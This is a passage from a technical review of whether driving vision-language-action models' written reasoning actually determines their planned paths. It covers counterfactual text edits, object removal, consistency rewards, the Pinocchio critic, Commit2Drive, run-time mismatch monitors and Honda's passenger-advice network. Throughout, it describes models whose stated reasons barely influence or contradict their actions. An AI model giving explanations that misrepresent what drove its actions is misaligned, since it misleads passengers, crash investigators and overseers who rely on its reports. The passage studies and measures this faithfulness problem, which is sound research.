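| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.261 | 0.037 | 0.112 | 0.667 | 0.440 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | −0.018 | 0.107 | 0.022 | 0.178 | 0.194 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.483 | 0.101 | 0.070 | 0.219 | 0.027 | 3.24 |
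| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.639 | 0.600 | 0.475 | 0.005 | 0.098 | 3.28 |

For AutoVLA and ORION, changing the meaning of the reasoning text had an average effect 3.3% as large as the camera effect, compared with 15.7% for deleting the text or replacing it with filler. These models respond more to whether the reasoning slot contains normal text than to what the text means. Part of that response may be disruption from unusual input, such as a row of dots. AutoVLA is also somewhat more sensitive to meaning than the average suggests, since rewriting its decision had 8% of the camera effect on DriveLM and 10% on PhysicalAI-AV.

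Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Changing the sentence's meaning had 14% to 19% of the camera effect, depending on the edit, but deleting the sentence moved the path hardly any further than rewording it did. The sentence therefore seems redundant in normal driving, because the model plans much the same path without it. A false sentence does change the path, so the model does not ignore the text.

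Camera blanking is a rough comparison for these effects because it removes the whole visible scene, while the edit changes one decision. It also doesn't show how far the path should have moved if the model had followed the new sentence. Reversing a half-metre nudge should move the path by a metre at most. But if a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the edit calls for braking evenly to a stop over six seconds, its path should differ from the original by 10 metres on average. An average of 0.64 metres could mean that Alpamayo-1.5 follows most edits about nudges and few about speed, or that it responds slightly to all of them.

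There is also a safety reason for a model not to follow these edits fully. The false sentence contradicts the images, so a model that followed it completely might steer into the truck. A weak response could mean that the model checks the text against the camera images. Still, a passenger who reads the sentence as the reason for the manoeuvre would overestimate its influence on the model.

### Removing the object that the text mentions

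A reasoning trace could be faithful without affecting what the car does. For example, a driving VLA might produce both its sentence and its path from the same internal state. The sentence could then be true even if editing it didn't change the path. One way to check is to change the scene and see whether the sentence and the path change together.

Manalu and colleagues did this by erasing the object that the model had given as its reason. Software outlined the object in the first frame where it was visible and tracked it through the later frames, and people corrected the outlines. An image-editing model called ObjectClear then filled in the background. It also removes shadows, reflections and glare, because the red glow of a brake light could reveal an erased car. Five people rated its edits 4.61 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.65 and 3.40 for two other methods. The edited frames look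 much more like a normal road scene than frames with the black patches of causal filtering.

The edited scenes covered 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. Once an object was removed, the models' reasoning no longer cited it, so the text does depend on what the cameras show. But the new path did not always match the new reasoning. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 had planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck on the left. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues give examples of such mismatches but don't report how often they occur.

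### Does the car go the way it says?

Manalu and colleagues used a simpler check that requires no editing. They took the scenes where a model's reasoning contained a definite plan to go left or right, and looked at whether the path ended to the left or right of the car's starting position.

| Model and dataset | Path ended on the stated side | Gap between typical "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
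| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | not given |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

The side on which the path ends is a poor measure of a nudge, so the Alpamayo models' chance-level results may be misleading. *Alpamayo-R1* defines an in-lane nudge as a temporary shift within the lane, and an out-of-lane nudge as a brief crossing of the lane line followed by a return. Its paths cover about six seconds, so the car may be back in the middle of its lane by the end.

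A bend in the road can also hide the nudge. The model gives positions relative to the direction in which the car was pointing when it made the plan. Over a distance $s$ on a bend of radius $R$, the road moves sideways by about

$$\frac{s^2}{2R}$$

A car at 10 metres per second covers 60 metres in six seconds. On a gentle left bend with a radius of 500 metres, the road moves 3.6 metres to the left over that distance. If the car nudges half a metre to the right and stays there, its path still ends 3.1 metres to the left, so the test counts this as a contradiction. If the test includes enough bends in both directions, a model that carried out every nudge correctly could score close to 50%.

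The figures for the Alpamayo models therefore don't show that their paths contradict their words in half the scenes. The figures would be more worrying if many of the 155 statements concerned turns or lane changes, which should show up at the end of the path. A better measure would be the path's sideways distance from the centre of the lane when the car passes the obstacle. Another option is to compare the paths the model plans after "nudge left" and "nudge right" in the same scene, because the bend then cancels out.

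The same caution applies to AutoVLA's high score. The left and right endpoints are typically 7 metres apart, about the width of two lanes, which suggests that many of its statements were about turns. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction as input, which could determine the direction of both the text and the path. That would explain why the path matches the stated direction about 90% of the time even though changing the stated decision barely moves the path.

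### Five false reasons at a green light

*CausalDriveBench* reports an even weaker effect than Manalu and colleagues found, though only in a single scene, where a car is accelerating straight ahead through a green light. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with five false versions: a pedestrian is approaching the crossing, the light has turned red and the car must brake at once, the car should accelerate hard, it should turn left, or it should turn right. A model that followed its reasoning would have produced five clearly different paths.

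Alpamayo-1.5 produced almost the same path each time, even when the researchers hid the images and the car's past motion. The false reasons also had little effect on OpenREAD, a driving VLA based on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, as long as it had the images. Without the images, its paths began to spread out, and they spread further when the researchers hid the past motion too. OpenREAD's text can evidently affect its path, but only when better information is missing.

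In a larger, related test, the benchmark gave models 1,000 questions with a changed premise, such as a light being red instead of green, and asked for a new path. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases, and Alpamayo-1.5's in 34.0%. The best model, WiseAD, made a meaningful change in the right direction in 48.7%. The false information came from the question instead of the model's own reasoning, but the results fit those from the edits by Manalu and colleagues, in which ORION responded little to changed meaning and Alpamayo-1.5 responded more.

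*CausalDriveBench* also reports that, across 13 models, accuracy on questions about causes had almost no correlation (about −0.1) with path error. Answering these questions well and driving well are therefore separate skills in current models. The correlation does not show whether a given model's written reasoning determines its path, because a model could follow its reasoning closely and still reason badly.

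### Inert or merely weak?

All three studies find that the written reasoning has much less influence on the path than other inputs. In the models that Song and colleagues trained, the text about the car's motion was the dominant input. In the other two studies, the images mattered much more than the reasoning. The studies disagree about whether the reasoning has any influence. Song and colleagues call it a byproduct and *CausalDriveBench* calls it "functionally decorative", while Manalu and colleagues describe the link as weak and dependent on the model.

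The studies disagree most clearly on Alpamayo-1.5, which two of them tested. In *CausalDriveBench*, none of the five false reasons visibly changed its path, but the path shifted by about half a metre or more on average when Manalu and colleagues changed its written decision. The second result is more reliable because it comes from 349 events, with three random seeds each and a control for wording. *CausalDriveBench* judged the spread of the paths from plots of one scene, where a half-metre shift on a path tens of metres long would be easy to miss. That scene also had a clear green light, so the text may have had less influence than it would in an ambiguous scene. The input may matter too, since Manalu and colleagues used recordings in Alpamayo's native format, while *CausalDriveBench* used nuScenes, which has a different camera setup.

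Architecture explains only some of the differences between models. ORION's single planning token may be part of the reason it responds so little to changes in the meaning of its reasoning. But AutoVLA can draw on every word of its reasoning when it writes its path, and it still responds less to such changes than Alpamayo-1.5 does, whose path comes from a separate module.

Training seems to matter more. Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 share an architecture, but swapping the written decision moved the path by 0.070 metres in Alpamayo-R1 and 0.475 metres in Alpamayo-1.5. Negating the decision moved it by 0.101 and 0.600 metres respectively. The only difference Manalu and colleagues report between the two models is reinforcement learning, so that is the likely cause, though this is only one pair of models.

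The written reasoning therefore has some effect on what Alpamayo-1.5 does, and probably on what AutoVLA does. It may be inert in the models that Song and colleagues trained, where the state text was such an easy shortcut that the models didn't even need the images.

### Reasoning as a training aid

Developers can defend written reasoning even if it does not steer the car, because learning to explain a scene may improve a network's internal representation of it. The planner can then use that representation without using the written reasoning. Jin and colleagues found the reverse effect in ADAPT, where learning to predict the driving improved the explanations.

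ORION provides some evidence for this defence. When Fu and colleagues trained it on questions about the scene as well as on planning, its driving score in simulation, which combines progress along the route with penalties for violations, rose from 74.10 to 77.74. It successfully completed 54.6% of the 220 routes, up from 44.7%, or about 22 more routes. Since ORION's path barely changes with the meaning of its text, the gain probably came from what the network learned in training.

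*Alpamayo-R1* also reports gains. Nvidia's researchers trained one version of a small model to predict only paths and another to write reasoning first. They had each version generate six paths and measured how far the best one was from the path actually driven. Over six seconds, the average error was 0.834 metres without reasoning and 0.794 with it. On a set of difficult scenes, reasoning reduced the error from 0.994 to 0.868 metres, about 13%.

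The reasoning version also wrote its reasoning during the test, so we can't tell from these figures alone how much of the benefit came from learning to reason and how much from having the text available. The deletion test by Manalu and colleagues helps separate the two, though it used a later and larger model, Alpamayo-1.5. Deleting that model's sentence changed its path hardly more than paraphrasing it did, so the benefit of reasoning seems to be mostly in the model's weights already. If so, the car could drive about as well without writing the sentence.

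Song and colleagues found no such benefit from training with reasoning, but their tests may have been unable to detect one. With the extra questions, ORION's average path error stayed at 0.68 metres, even though the model completed many more routes in simulation. Path error mostly rewards carrying on as before. The benefits of understanding a scene are more likely to appear when the car has to merge, overtake or brake for someone, and its choice affects what happens next.

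This defence justifies the cost of collecting reasoning for training, but it does not support using the trace as an explanation. If a car drives just as well with its written reasoning deleted, a crash investigator cannot assume that the reasoning in the log caused the car's actions.

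## Can a model be trained so that its stated reason governs its action?

Imitation training compares a driving VLA's text with a reference text and its path with a recorded one, but never checks the two outputs against each other. To fix this, researchers have mainly tried rewarding the model when its text and path match, training a second network to check each step from the camera images to the path, and redesigning the planner so that a different decision produces a different path. The evidence that the words control the car is strongest for the redesign, but it ties the path to a decision such as "slow down", not to the reason for slowing down.

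### Rewarding text and path for agreeing

*Alpamayo-R1* describes a simple reward for consistency, used in reinforcement learning. The model produces several outputs for one scene, each with a reasoning trace and a path. For each output, a program:

1. converts the path into basic movements, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left";
2. searches the text for the behaviour it describes;
3. gives a reward of 1 if the text and the path agree on both speed and steering, and 0 if they disagree on either or if the text contains no decision it can recognise.

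Training then makes an output more likely if its reward $r_i$ is above the group's average $\bar{r}$, using the difference $A_i=r_i-\bar{r}$. If one output in four matches, the average is 0.25, so $A_i$ is 0.75 for the matching output and −0.25 for the others.

Nvidia's researchers combined this reward with two others. The first uses a large reasoning model to grade the trace from 0 to 5 against a reference trace. The second is a safety reward that penalises bad paths, including those that lead to collisions. The table shows the effect on a small version of the model with half a billion weights.

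| Training | Average displacement error | Reasoning grade | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reasoning reward added | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Reasoning and consistency rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| All three rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the reasoning improved the text but made it match the path less well. Adding the consistency reward left the reasoning grade at 4.5 and reduced the path error, so the model changed its paths rather than just rewording its text to fit them. For example, before this training, the model wrote that the car would stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but its path stopped halfway and never resumed. Afterwards, the path included both the stop and the acceleration.

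Better paths still don't show that the model uses its text to plan them, because training may have improved both outputs separately. The matching rule also doesn't depend on the stated cause. If the car brakes, "slow down for the red light" and "slow down for the pedestrian" both earn a 1. Only the reasoning grade depends on the cause, and it is based on comparing the text with an account of why a human driver acted, not with what influenced the network.

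The downloadable version of Alpamayo-R1, which has about 10 billion weights, does not seem to have been trained with this reward. Manalu and colleagues say that it learned by imitation only, and its model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025), which uses the model's new name, doesn't mention reinforcement learning. Alpamayo 1.5 probably was trained with some version of the reward. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) says that Alpamayo 1.5 went through reinforcement learning but does not list the rewards. A later product summary, NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, says of the model family in general that this stage "enforces reasoning-action consistency".

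Reinforcement learning may not be the only reason Alpamayo 1.5 responds more to edited decisions than Alpamayo-R1 does. According to the announcement, Nvidia also moved the model to a newer vision-language model, Cosmos-Reason2, in the same update.

### Pinocchio: a critic that checks five links

A model's stated reasoning can match its planned path and still misdescribe the road. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) began by comparing an Alpamayo model before and after reinforcement learning. For 200 samples, an annotator judged whether the two versions' texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version had planned the more accurate path.

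The sideways error fell most reliably when the annotator preferred the newer text, but it also fell when neither text fitted the scene and when the older text was better. Foutter and colleagues call the connection between reasoning quality and driving "inconclusive", which is fair given 200 samples split into six categories.

Their remedy is Pinocchio, a critic network that checks the reasoning step by step. The driving model has to write its reasoning in a fixed order:

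- **Scene:** a fallen tree blocks the lane, and the lane to the left is clear.
- **Justification:** moving over will take the car past the tree.
- **Manoeuvre:** one decision about speed and one about position, such as "lane change left".
- **Path:** 24 positions over the next six seconds.

In the ideal case, each step depends only on the step before it:

$$\pi(a,z\mid o)=p(z_1\mid o)\,p(z_2\mid z_1)\,p(z_3\mid z_2)\,p(a\mid z_3)$$

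Here $o$ is the camera images and the car's own state, $z_1$ is the scene description, $z_2$ is the justification, $z_3$ is the manoeuvre and $a$ is the path. If someone replaced "keep lane" with "turn right" in such a model, the car would turn right regardless of what the cameras showed.

Pinocchio checks the four links in this chain and a fifth, from the justification directly to the path. The fifth link catches a path that fits the manoeuvre's label but not the explanation. Foutter and colleagues define the consistency of a whole output as

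$$\mathcal{F}=\prod_{(u,v)}R(u,v)$$

where $R(u,v)$ is 1 if a link holds and 0 if it does not. A single broken link therefore makes $\mathcal{F}$ zero.

They prove that consistency is necessary for faithfulness. If every step really comes from the one before and the judge makes no mistakes, every link holds and $\mathcal{F}=1$. A broken link therefore shows that the model is not faithful in this sense. But consistency does not guarantee faithfulness, because a network could choose a lane change directly from the images, then write a scene description, a justification and a manoeuvre that all fit together. Every link would hold, even if editing the text had no effect on the path.

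The ideal chain is also too strict for a working car. "Lane change left" does not specify how sharply the road bends or how far away the next car is, so the planner has to use the images as well. The model that Foutter and colleagues trained does this, which means its path can still bypass the text.

### What the critic improved

To train Pinocchio, Foutter and colleagues collected 40,000 outputs, some of which they had deliberately corrupted, and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro label each link as consistent or inconsistent. Four human annotators also labeled a sample of 100 outputs, and Gemini agreed with the majority of them 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link. Pinocchio then learned to predict Gemini's labels, with a balanced accuracy of 87%.

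During reinforcement learning, the driving model receives a reward for a low path error, along with the logarithm of Pinocchio's confidence that each link is consistent. A confidence of 90% lowers the total reward by 0.11, while 10% lowers it by 2.30. The table shows results on about 20,000 German scenes, after training on American ones.

| Training | Path error | All five links hold | Scene fits images | Path fits justification |
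|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| Path reward | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Path reward and reasoning judge | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Path reward and Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

Pinocchio's headline gains of 4% and 18% are in percentage points. It scored 61.4%, while two other models scored 57.5% and 43.4%. It also raised the path error by about 4% compared with the path reward alone. On American scenes, it led the reasoning judge by only 2.4 points. That judge compares the model's reasoning with reference reasoning, so it is more like Alpamayo-R1's reasoning grade than its consistency reward. These results therefore don't show that Pinocchio outperforms the simple matching rule.

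Gemini also judged the final test, so part of the improvement may come from the model learning to match Gemini's judgments of consistency, including the mistaken ones. Even by those judgments, nearly 39% of the outputs still had at least one broken link.

Foutter and colleagues also used Gemini to add hazards such as fires, falling cyclists and oncoming vehicles to 66 scenes. They counted a success when the text and the path both responded to the hazard and the text correctly explained the response. The Pinocchio-trained model succeeded in 7.6% of cases and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6%. Assuming one output per scene, that is about five scenes compared with three, too few to rule out chance.

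### A path chosen before its reason

In the hazard test, the Pinocchio-trained model's path responded to the hazard in 31.8% of cases, or about 21 scenes, but the text also explained the response in only about five of them. Gemini may have misclassified some ordinary braking as a response. Still, the result suggests that hazards often influenced the path without going through the written reasoning, even after training for consistency.

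Rewarding a model when its stated reason matches its action cannot ensure that the reason governs the action. Suppose one network writes "stop for the pedestrian" and uses that sentence to plan a stop. A second network plans the stop directly from the images and writes the sentence to match. The second network may output the sentence before the path, but its internal state can already contain the choice of path. If both networks produce the same sentence and path in every training scene, a critic that receives only those outputs must give them the same reward.

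Researchers can distinguish the two networks only by editing the sentence, as Manalu and colleagues did. Training can include such edits, but each altered decision needs a correct path, and recordings contain only the path the driver took.

### Commit2Drive: one scene, several correct paths

*Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) builds on MindDrive, a vision-language-action driving model whose stated speed decision selects one of seven candidate paths. On 86% of the frames examined, all seven candidates amounted to the same decision, so the stated decision made little difference to how the car drove. *Commit2Drive* generates the missing paths for the other decisions.

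In Commit2Drive, the language model commits to stopping, slowing down, keeping speed or accelerating, and gives a target speed or stopping distance. A component called the Maneuver Bank converts this *commitment* into numbers for the planner without using the language model's internal state. The planner receives these numbers along with its own information about the scene.

The planner could still ignore the commitment if each scene had only one correct path. Zhang and colleagues therefore add paths for other decisions, which follow the expert driver's route from the simulated training data at recalculated speeds. For a car travelling at 8 metres per second, the generated "slow down" path ends at 5.6 metres per second after three seconds, and the "accelerate" path ends at 9.5. The images are the same for each decision, so the planner can produce the right path only by using the commitment.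 Zhang and colleagues leave out alternatives that would hit another road user or break certain traffic rules, such as keeping speed towards a nearby red light.

They then forced the model to use a different decision from the one it had chosen. The path followed the forced decision on at least 99% of frames, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive. This shows that the stated decision controls the planned speed, which a score for how well the two match could not show.

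On ten simulated routes, Commit2Drive's stated decision disagreed with its planned path on 1.8% of frames, compared with 83.5% for MindDrive. MindDrive's rate was so high partly because it learned from labels that often disagreed with what the expert driver did next. In a separate comparison, training without the alternative paths raised Commit2Drive's mismatch rate from 2.0% to 25.0%, a larger increase than removing the Maneuver Bank caused.

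With this change, Commit2Drive takes about 260 milliseconds per step, only slightly longer than MindDrive's 246. Its driving score in simulation was 78.50, close to MindDrive's published 78.04 and above the 73.24 that Zhang and colleagues measured when they ran MindDrive themselves.

The commitment covers only speed, and although the model learns to keep it, nothing blocks a path that breaks it. The car also replans at every step, and its actual motion over the next three seconds differed from the stated decision on 52.4% of frames. A passenger who read "slow down" could often see the car do something else.

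The forced-decision test also begins after the model has made its choice. It shows that "slow down" makes the car slow down, but not that the pedestrian in the model's description of the scene led it to choose "slow down". To test that, a developer would have to change the description and check whether the decision changed too.

### Revising the plan or rejecting it

A driving VLA can also criticise its own plan before acting on it. In *Counterfactual VLA*, Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a model, CF-VLA, to write a timed plan, such as "keep speed, then turn right". The model then either plans the path directly or first writes a critique and a corrected plan. To create the training examples, they found scenes where a correct plan would have improved the path, and had a larger model explain what was wrong with the original plan.

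CF-VLA's path does depend on its written plan. When Peng and colleagues gave an earlier version the correct plan, taken from the recorded drive, the error of the best of six paths fell from 0.841 to 0.483 metres. The benefit of the critiques is less clear:

| Version | Error of best path | Share of plans criticised |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version, no critiques | 0.841 m | 0% |
| Earlier version, trained further on the difficult scenes | 0.791 m | 0% |
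| CF-VLA, critiques turned off | 0.790 m | 0% |
| CF-VLA, critiques optional | 0.765 m | 15% |
| CF-VLA, critiques forced | 0.932 m | 100% |

About two-thirds of the improvement remained with the critiques turned off, and extra training on the difficult scenes produced almost the same gain without any critiques. Forcing the model to write a critique every time made its plans worse, probably because all the critiques in its training data were of faulty plans, so it learned to find fault even with good ones.

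Run-time monitors leave the model unchanged and check each output as the car drives. Foutter and colleagues describe *Do What You Say* (2025), a system that discards actions conflicting with a robot's written plan. Zhang and colleagues cite *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), which monitors driving models for mismatches between reasoning and path. Commit2Drive's fixed rule for reading a speed decision from a path could also serve as a monitor, though Zhang and colleagues did not use it that way.

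A monitor can detect a stated reason that contradicts the car's path, but not a false reason that happens to fit it. When it finds a contradiction, it also has to determine whether the text or the path is wrong. When MindDrive's stated decision conflicted with its path on recorded driving, the decision was wrong in 71% of cases and the path in 13%, so a monitor that always made the car follow the text would usually replace a good path with a worse one.

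## What happens when a passenger's advice is fed into the controller?

In 2019, Kim and colleagues built a driving network that combines the camera image with a sentence of advice, such as "there is a pedestrian crossing". On recorded drives, the right kind of sentence brought the network's speed or steering closer to the human driver's. However, the people who wrote the sentences had already watched what the driver did, so the result is weaker than it looks.

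*Explainable and Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis from the same project, presents such advice as a remedy for unsafe driving in situations unlike the training data.

### How a sentence changes the map and the command

The controller extends Kim and Canny's 2017 design to predict speed as well as steering angle. Five convolutional layers turn each frame into 240 cells of 64 numbers. An LSTM takes in the advice word by word and condenses it into another 64 numbers, the vector $\mathbf{u}$. The network then multiplies each cell's numbers by this vector, entry by entry:

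$$\mathbf{z}_{t,i}=\mathbf{x}_{t,i}\odot\mathbf{u}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_{t,i}$ holds the features of cell $i$ in frame $t$. The network scores the cells, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights $\alpha_{t,i}$. The 2019 formulas leave it unclear whether the scores come from $\mathbf{x}$ or from $\mathbf{z}$, but the follow-up by Kim and colleagues in 2020, which reuses the method, computes them from $\mathbf{z}$. After weighting the cells, the 2019 network multiplies by the advice vector once more:

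$$\mathbf{c}_{t,i}=\alpha_{t,i}\,\mathbf{x}_{t,i}\odot\mathbf{u}$$

The last layers turn all 240 results, together with the memory of earlier frames, into a speed and a steering angle.

A toy network with two cells shows the effect. Each cell holds one number for pedestrians and one for lane lines, so the pedestrian's cell is (1, 0) and the lane line's is (0, 1). The network scores a cell by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching entry of $\mathbf{u}$ and adding the results. Suppose the trained network sets $\mathbf{u}$ to (1, 1) without advice and to (2, 0.5) with the advice "there is a pedestrian crossing".

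| | No advice | With the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Attention on the pedestrian's cell | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Attention on the lane line's cell | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Pedestrian signal that reaches the controller | 0.50 | 1.64 |
| Lane-line signal that reaches the controller | 0.50 | 0.09 |

The sentence has shifted the attention map towards the pedestrian and more than tripled the pedestrian signal the controller uses. The second multiplication matters most for advice such as "go straight", which doesn't mention anything to look at. Kim and colleagues argue that attention alone may not be enough to convey such advice, so they made the sentence affect the command more directly.

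Multiplication also limits what advice can do. If the convolutional layers barely respond to a pedestrian in dark clothes, the numbers in that pedestrian's cell are near zero, and multiplying them leaves them near zero. The same vector multiplies all 240 cells, so advice can strengthen the response to pedestrians everywhere in the picture but cannot directly single out the one on the left.

### Why call it advice?

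Kim and colleagues want the controller to stay mainly in charge because a passenger may not be watching the road. They expect people to give much of their advice before the car sets off, such as "drive gently" if someone gets carsick. The network can then compute the advice vector in advance. The vector stays the same for the whole event, while the image features change with every frame.

Researchers have studied two kinds of advice. Goal-oriented advice is about what to do, such as "stop at the intersection". Stimulus-driven advice is about what to notice, such as "there is a pedestrian crossing". Their network receives both through the same input, with no label to tell them apart.

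The terms "goal-oriented" and "stimulus-driven" come from an earlier Honda project. *Toward Driving Scene Understanding* (Ramanishka, Chen and colleagues, 2018) used them to label what drivers did. A left turn or a merge was goal-oriented because it served the trip, and a stop for a stopped car was stimulus-driven because something on the road caused it. The advice study uses the terms differently, classing "Stop at the red light" as goal-oriented because it tells the car what to do, even though the light causes the stop.

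The network also has to drive when nobody is giving advice. Kim and colleagues therefore made a second copy of the training data, in which they replaced every sentence with an invented word meaning "no advice".

Nothing else in the design prevents a passenger's advice from overriding the controller. Advice such as "turn left" is effectively an order, and the network has no separate step that could reject it. Training doesn't teach the network to reject bad advice either, because the advice in the training data always matches what the driver went on to do. Refusing a bad instruction is a separate ability, which researchers began to test on later models.

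### The Honda advice dataset

The Honda Research Institute-Advice Dataset (HAD) contains 5,675 video clips averaging about 20 seconds each, over 32 hours in total. The clips come from the 104 hours of driving that Ramanishka and colleagues recorded around the San Francisco Bay Area in 2017. Each clip shows one or two driving activities, such as a lane change or a stop, and includes the speed and steering-wheel angle from the car's electronics.

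The advice came from annotators who watched each clip, not from anyone in the car. Taking the viewpoint of a driving instructor, they described what the driver was doing and, separately, what the driver should pay attention to. They wrote 25,549 descriptions of actions and 20,080 of things to notice.

Kim and colleagues then turned the annotators' descriptions of the driver's actions into commands. "The driver went straight and stopped at an intersection" became "Go straight and stop at an intersection". For descriptions of things to notice, they changed only the tense, so "there was a pedestrian" became "there is a pedestrian". Another person proofread the results.

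### What the error figures show

The table gives the median errors relative to the human driver. The top row shows the 2017 attention network, retrained without advice to predict speed as well as steering.

| Advice in training | Advice in the test | Speed error | Steering-wheel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.98 km/h | 3.92° |
| Stimulus-driven | Stimulus-driven | 3.28 km/h | 3.78° |
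| Goal-oriented | Goal-oriented | 4.25 km/h | 3.53° |
| Both | Stimulus-driven | 3.78 km/h | 3.78° |
| Both | Goal-oriented | 3.78 km/h | 3.54° |

Telling the network what to notice reduced its speed error by 18%, and telling it what to do (goal-oriented advice) reduced its steering error by 10%. Kim and colleagues write that their advisable models "all gave better scores" than the models without advice, but their table shows an exception. Goal-oriented advice on its own raised the speed error by 7% and slightly lowered the correlation between the predicted speeds and the driver's, from 0.763 to 0.743.

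That is odd, because the advice is so often about stopping and slowing down. The reason may be that the advice lacks timing. "Go straight and stop at an intersection" applies to the whole clip, so it indicates that the car will stop but not when. Braking two seconds too early produces a large speed error. Direction is less sensitive to timing, because once the junction is in view, the main missing information is which way to go.

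The network trained on both kinds of advice had a speed error of 3.78 km/h with either kind in the test, so its speed predictions seem to depend little on which sentence it gets. Its steering depends on the sentence, since the error was about a quarter of a degree lower with goal-oriented advice. The table doesn't show how much the results varied across repeated training runs, so differences this small could partly be chance.

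A deeper image network reduced the speed error more than advice did. When Kim and colleagues replaced the five convolutional layers with Inception v3, a much deeper network, and kept both kinds of advice, the error fell from 3.78 to 2.89 km/h. That drop of 0.89 km/h is larger than the best reduction from stimulus-driven advice, 0.70 km/h.

The researchers also compared attention maps with and without advice. In the frames they show, mentioning a bus that is pulling out makes the area around the bus brighter, and the advised network attends more to construction cones and crossing pedestrians than the 2017 network does. They selected these examples and give no count of how often the map moved to the right object. They also did not check whether the speed or steering changed along with the map in those frames, so a passenger cannot tell from the maps whether the car has acted on the advice.

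### Keeping the benefit when nobody speaks

A car should watch for pedestrians whether or not a passenger mentions them. Kim and colleagues therefore added a penalty to training that makes the network's map without advice resemble its map with advice, which they call internalizing the advice:

$$\mathcal{L}_a=\lambda_a\sum_t\sum_i\alpha^{w}_{t,i}\log\frac{\alpha^{w}_{t,i}}{\alpha^{wo}_{t,i}}$$

Here $\alpha^{w}$ is the map with advice, $\alpha^{wo}$ is the map without it, and $\lambda_a$ is the strength of the penalty, which they set to 50. The sum is the same KL divergence used in 2018 to keep the sentence generator's map close to the controller's. In the two-cell example, the maps (0.82, 0.18) and (0.50, 0.50) have a divergence of 0.22. If the map without advice moves to (0.75, 0.25), the divergence falls to about 0.01.

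The network is trained to internalize only stimulus-driven advice. An instruction like "turn left" depends on where the passenger wants to go, so a network that internalized it would turn left without being asked.

The test without any advice gave these median errors:

| Network | Speed error | Steering-wheel error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without advice | 3.98 km/h | 3.92° |
| Trained with stimulus-driven advice | 3.55 km/h | 4.01° |
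| Trained with stimulus-driven advice and the penalty | 3.36 km/h | 3.96° |

Advice in both training and testing had lowered the speed error by 0.70 km/h. Without advice in testing, the network kept 0.43 km/h of that gain (about 61%), and with the penalty it kept 0.62 km/h (about 89%). Most of the reduction in speed error therefore comes from training with advice rather than from receiving it during the drive. The scene questions that improved ORION's driving seem to have worked similarly.

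Advice did not improve steering. Kim and colleagues say that control without advice is still better than in the other models, but both steering errors are slightly higher than the 3.92° error of the network that never had advice.

It is also uncertain how much of the speed gain comes from the content of the advice. The advised network has extra parts and trains on a second copy of every clip, and either could help by itself. Training the same network with advice from the wrong clips would show how much the content matters, but the paper reports no such test.

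The penalty also makes it harder for passengers to tell whether the network is using their advice. Kim and colleagues want the attention map to shift when someone gives advice, to show that it was received, but the penalty grows with the size of that shift. Training can reduce the penalty by making the network attend to pedestrians all the time, as intended, or by making it less responsive to advice. If the network had internalized the advice perfectly, mentioning a pedestrian would leave the map unchanged, just as it would if the network ignored the passenger.

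### Advice that gives away the answer

In the tests with advice, the network received a description of the same drive it had to predict. Suppose half the drivers at a junction turn left and half go straight. From the camera image alone, no network can be right more than half the time on average. A network that also receives "turn left" from someone who saw the car turn left can be right every time, even if it is no better at interpreting the image.

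Martinez-Sanchez and Greer (2026), in *Instructions Before Actions*, describe this difference between a real instruction and a label written afterwards. Let $A$ be the driver's path, $S$ the scene beforehand, and $L'$ the label. Then

$$P(A\mid \mathrm{do}(L'=\ell'),S)=P(A\mid S)$$

but in general

$$P(A\mid L'=\ell',S)\neq P(A\mid S)$$

The "do" in the first line means that someone sets the label by hand. Changing "turn left" to "turn right" after the drive cannot change where the car went. The second line means that the label can still help predict the path, because whoever wrote it knew the path. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer add that a network trained on such labels may still learn to follow new instructions, but a low error on the recorded drives doesn't show that it has.

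A camera cannot show where a passenger wants to go, so it is reasonable for a network to use goal-oriented advice such as "turn left" to choose a road. But it should be compared with a network that also knows the route, and the network without advice did not. Kim and colleagues made a closer comparison in 2020, on the BDD-X videos. One network received commands as sentences, and the other received one of four fixed commands, such as turning or merging. When the car's current speed was an extra input, both had a median path error of 1.35 metres. Without the speed input, the network that received sentences did slightly better, at 2.11 metres compared with 2.28.

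Some of the Honda advice includes details a passenger could not have known. One instruction is to drive through an intersection, turn left and "wait for someone to cross". A passenger giving this advice at the start of the clip would have had to foresee the person crossing.

Stimulus-driven advice can also reveal what the car did. One example in the dataset, "Pedestrians are crossing the street while he is turning", mentions the turn. Even "there is a pedestrian" may contain a hint, because annotators who have just watched the car are probably more likely to mention a pedestrian it stopped for than one it drove past.

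This objection does not apply to the tests without advice, since the network had no sentence to copy from. The fall in speed error from 3.98 to 3.36 km/h is therefore the paper's most convincing result, although it concerns a training method rather than a passenger's influence on the car.

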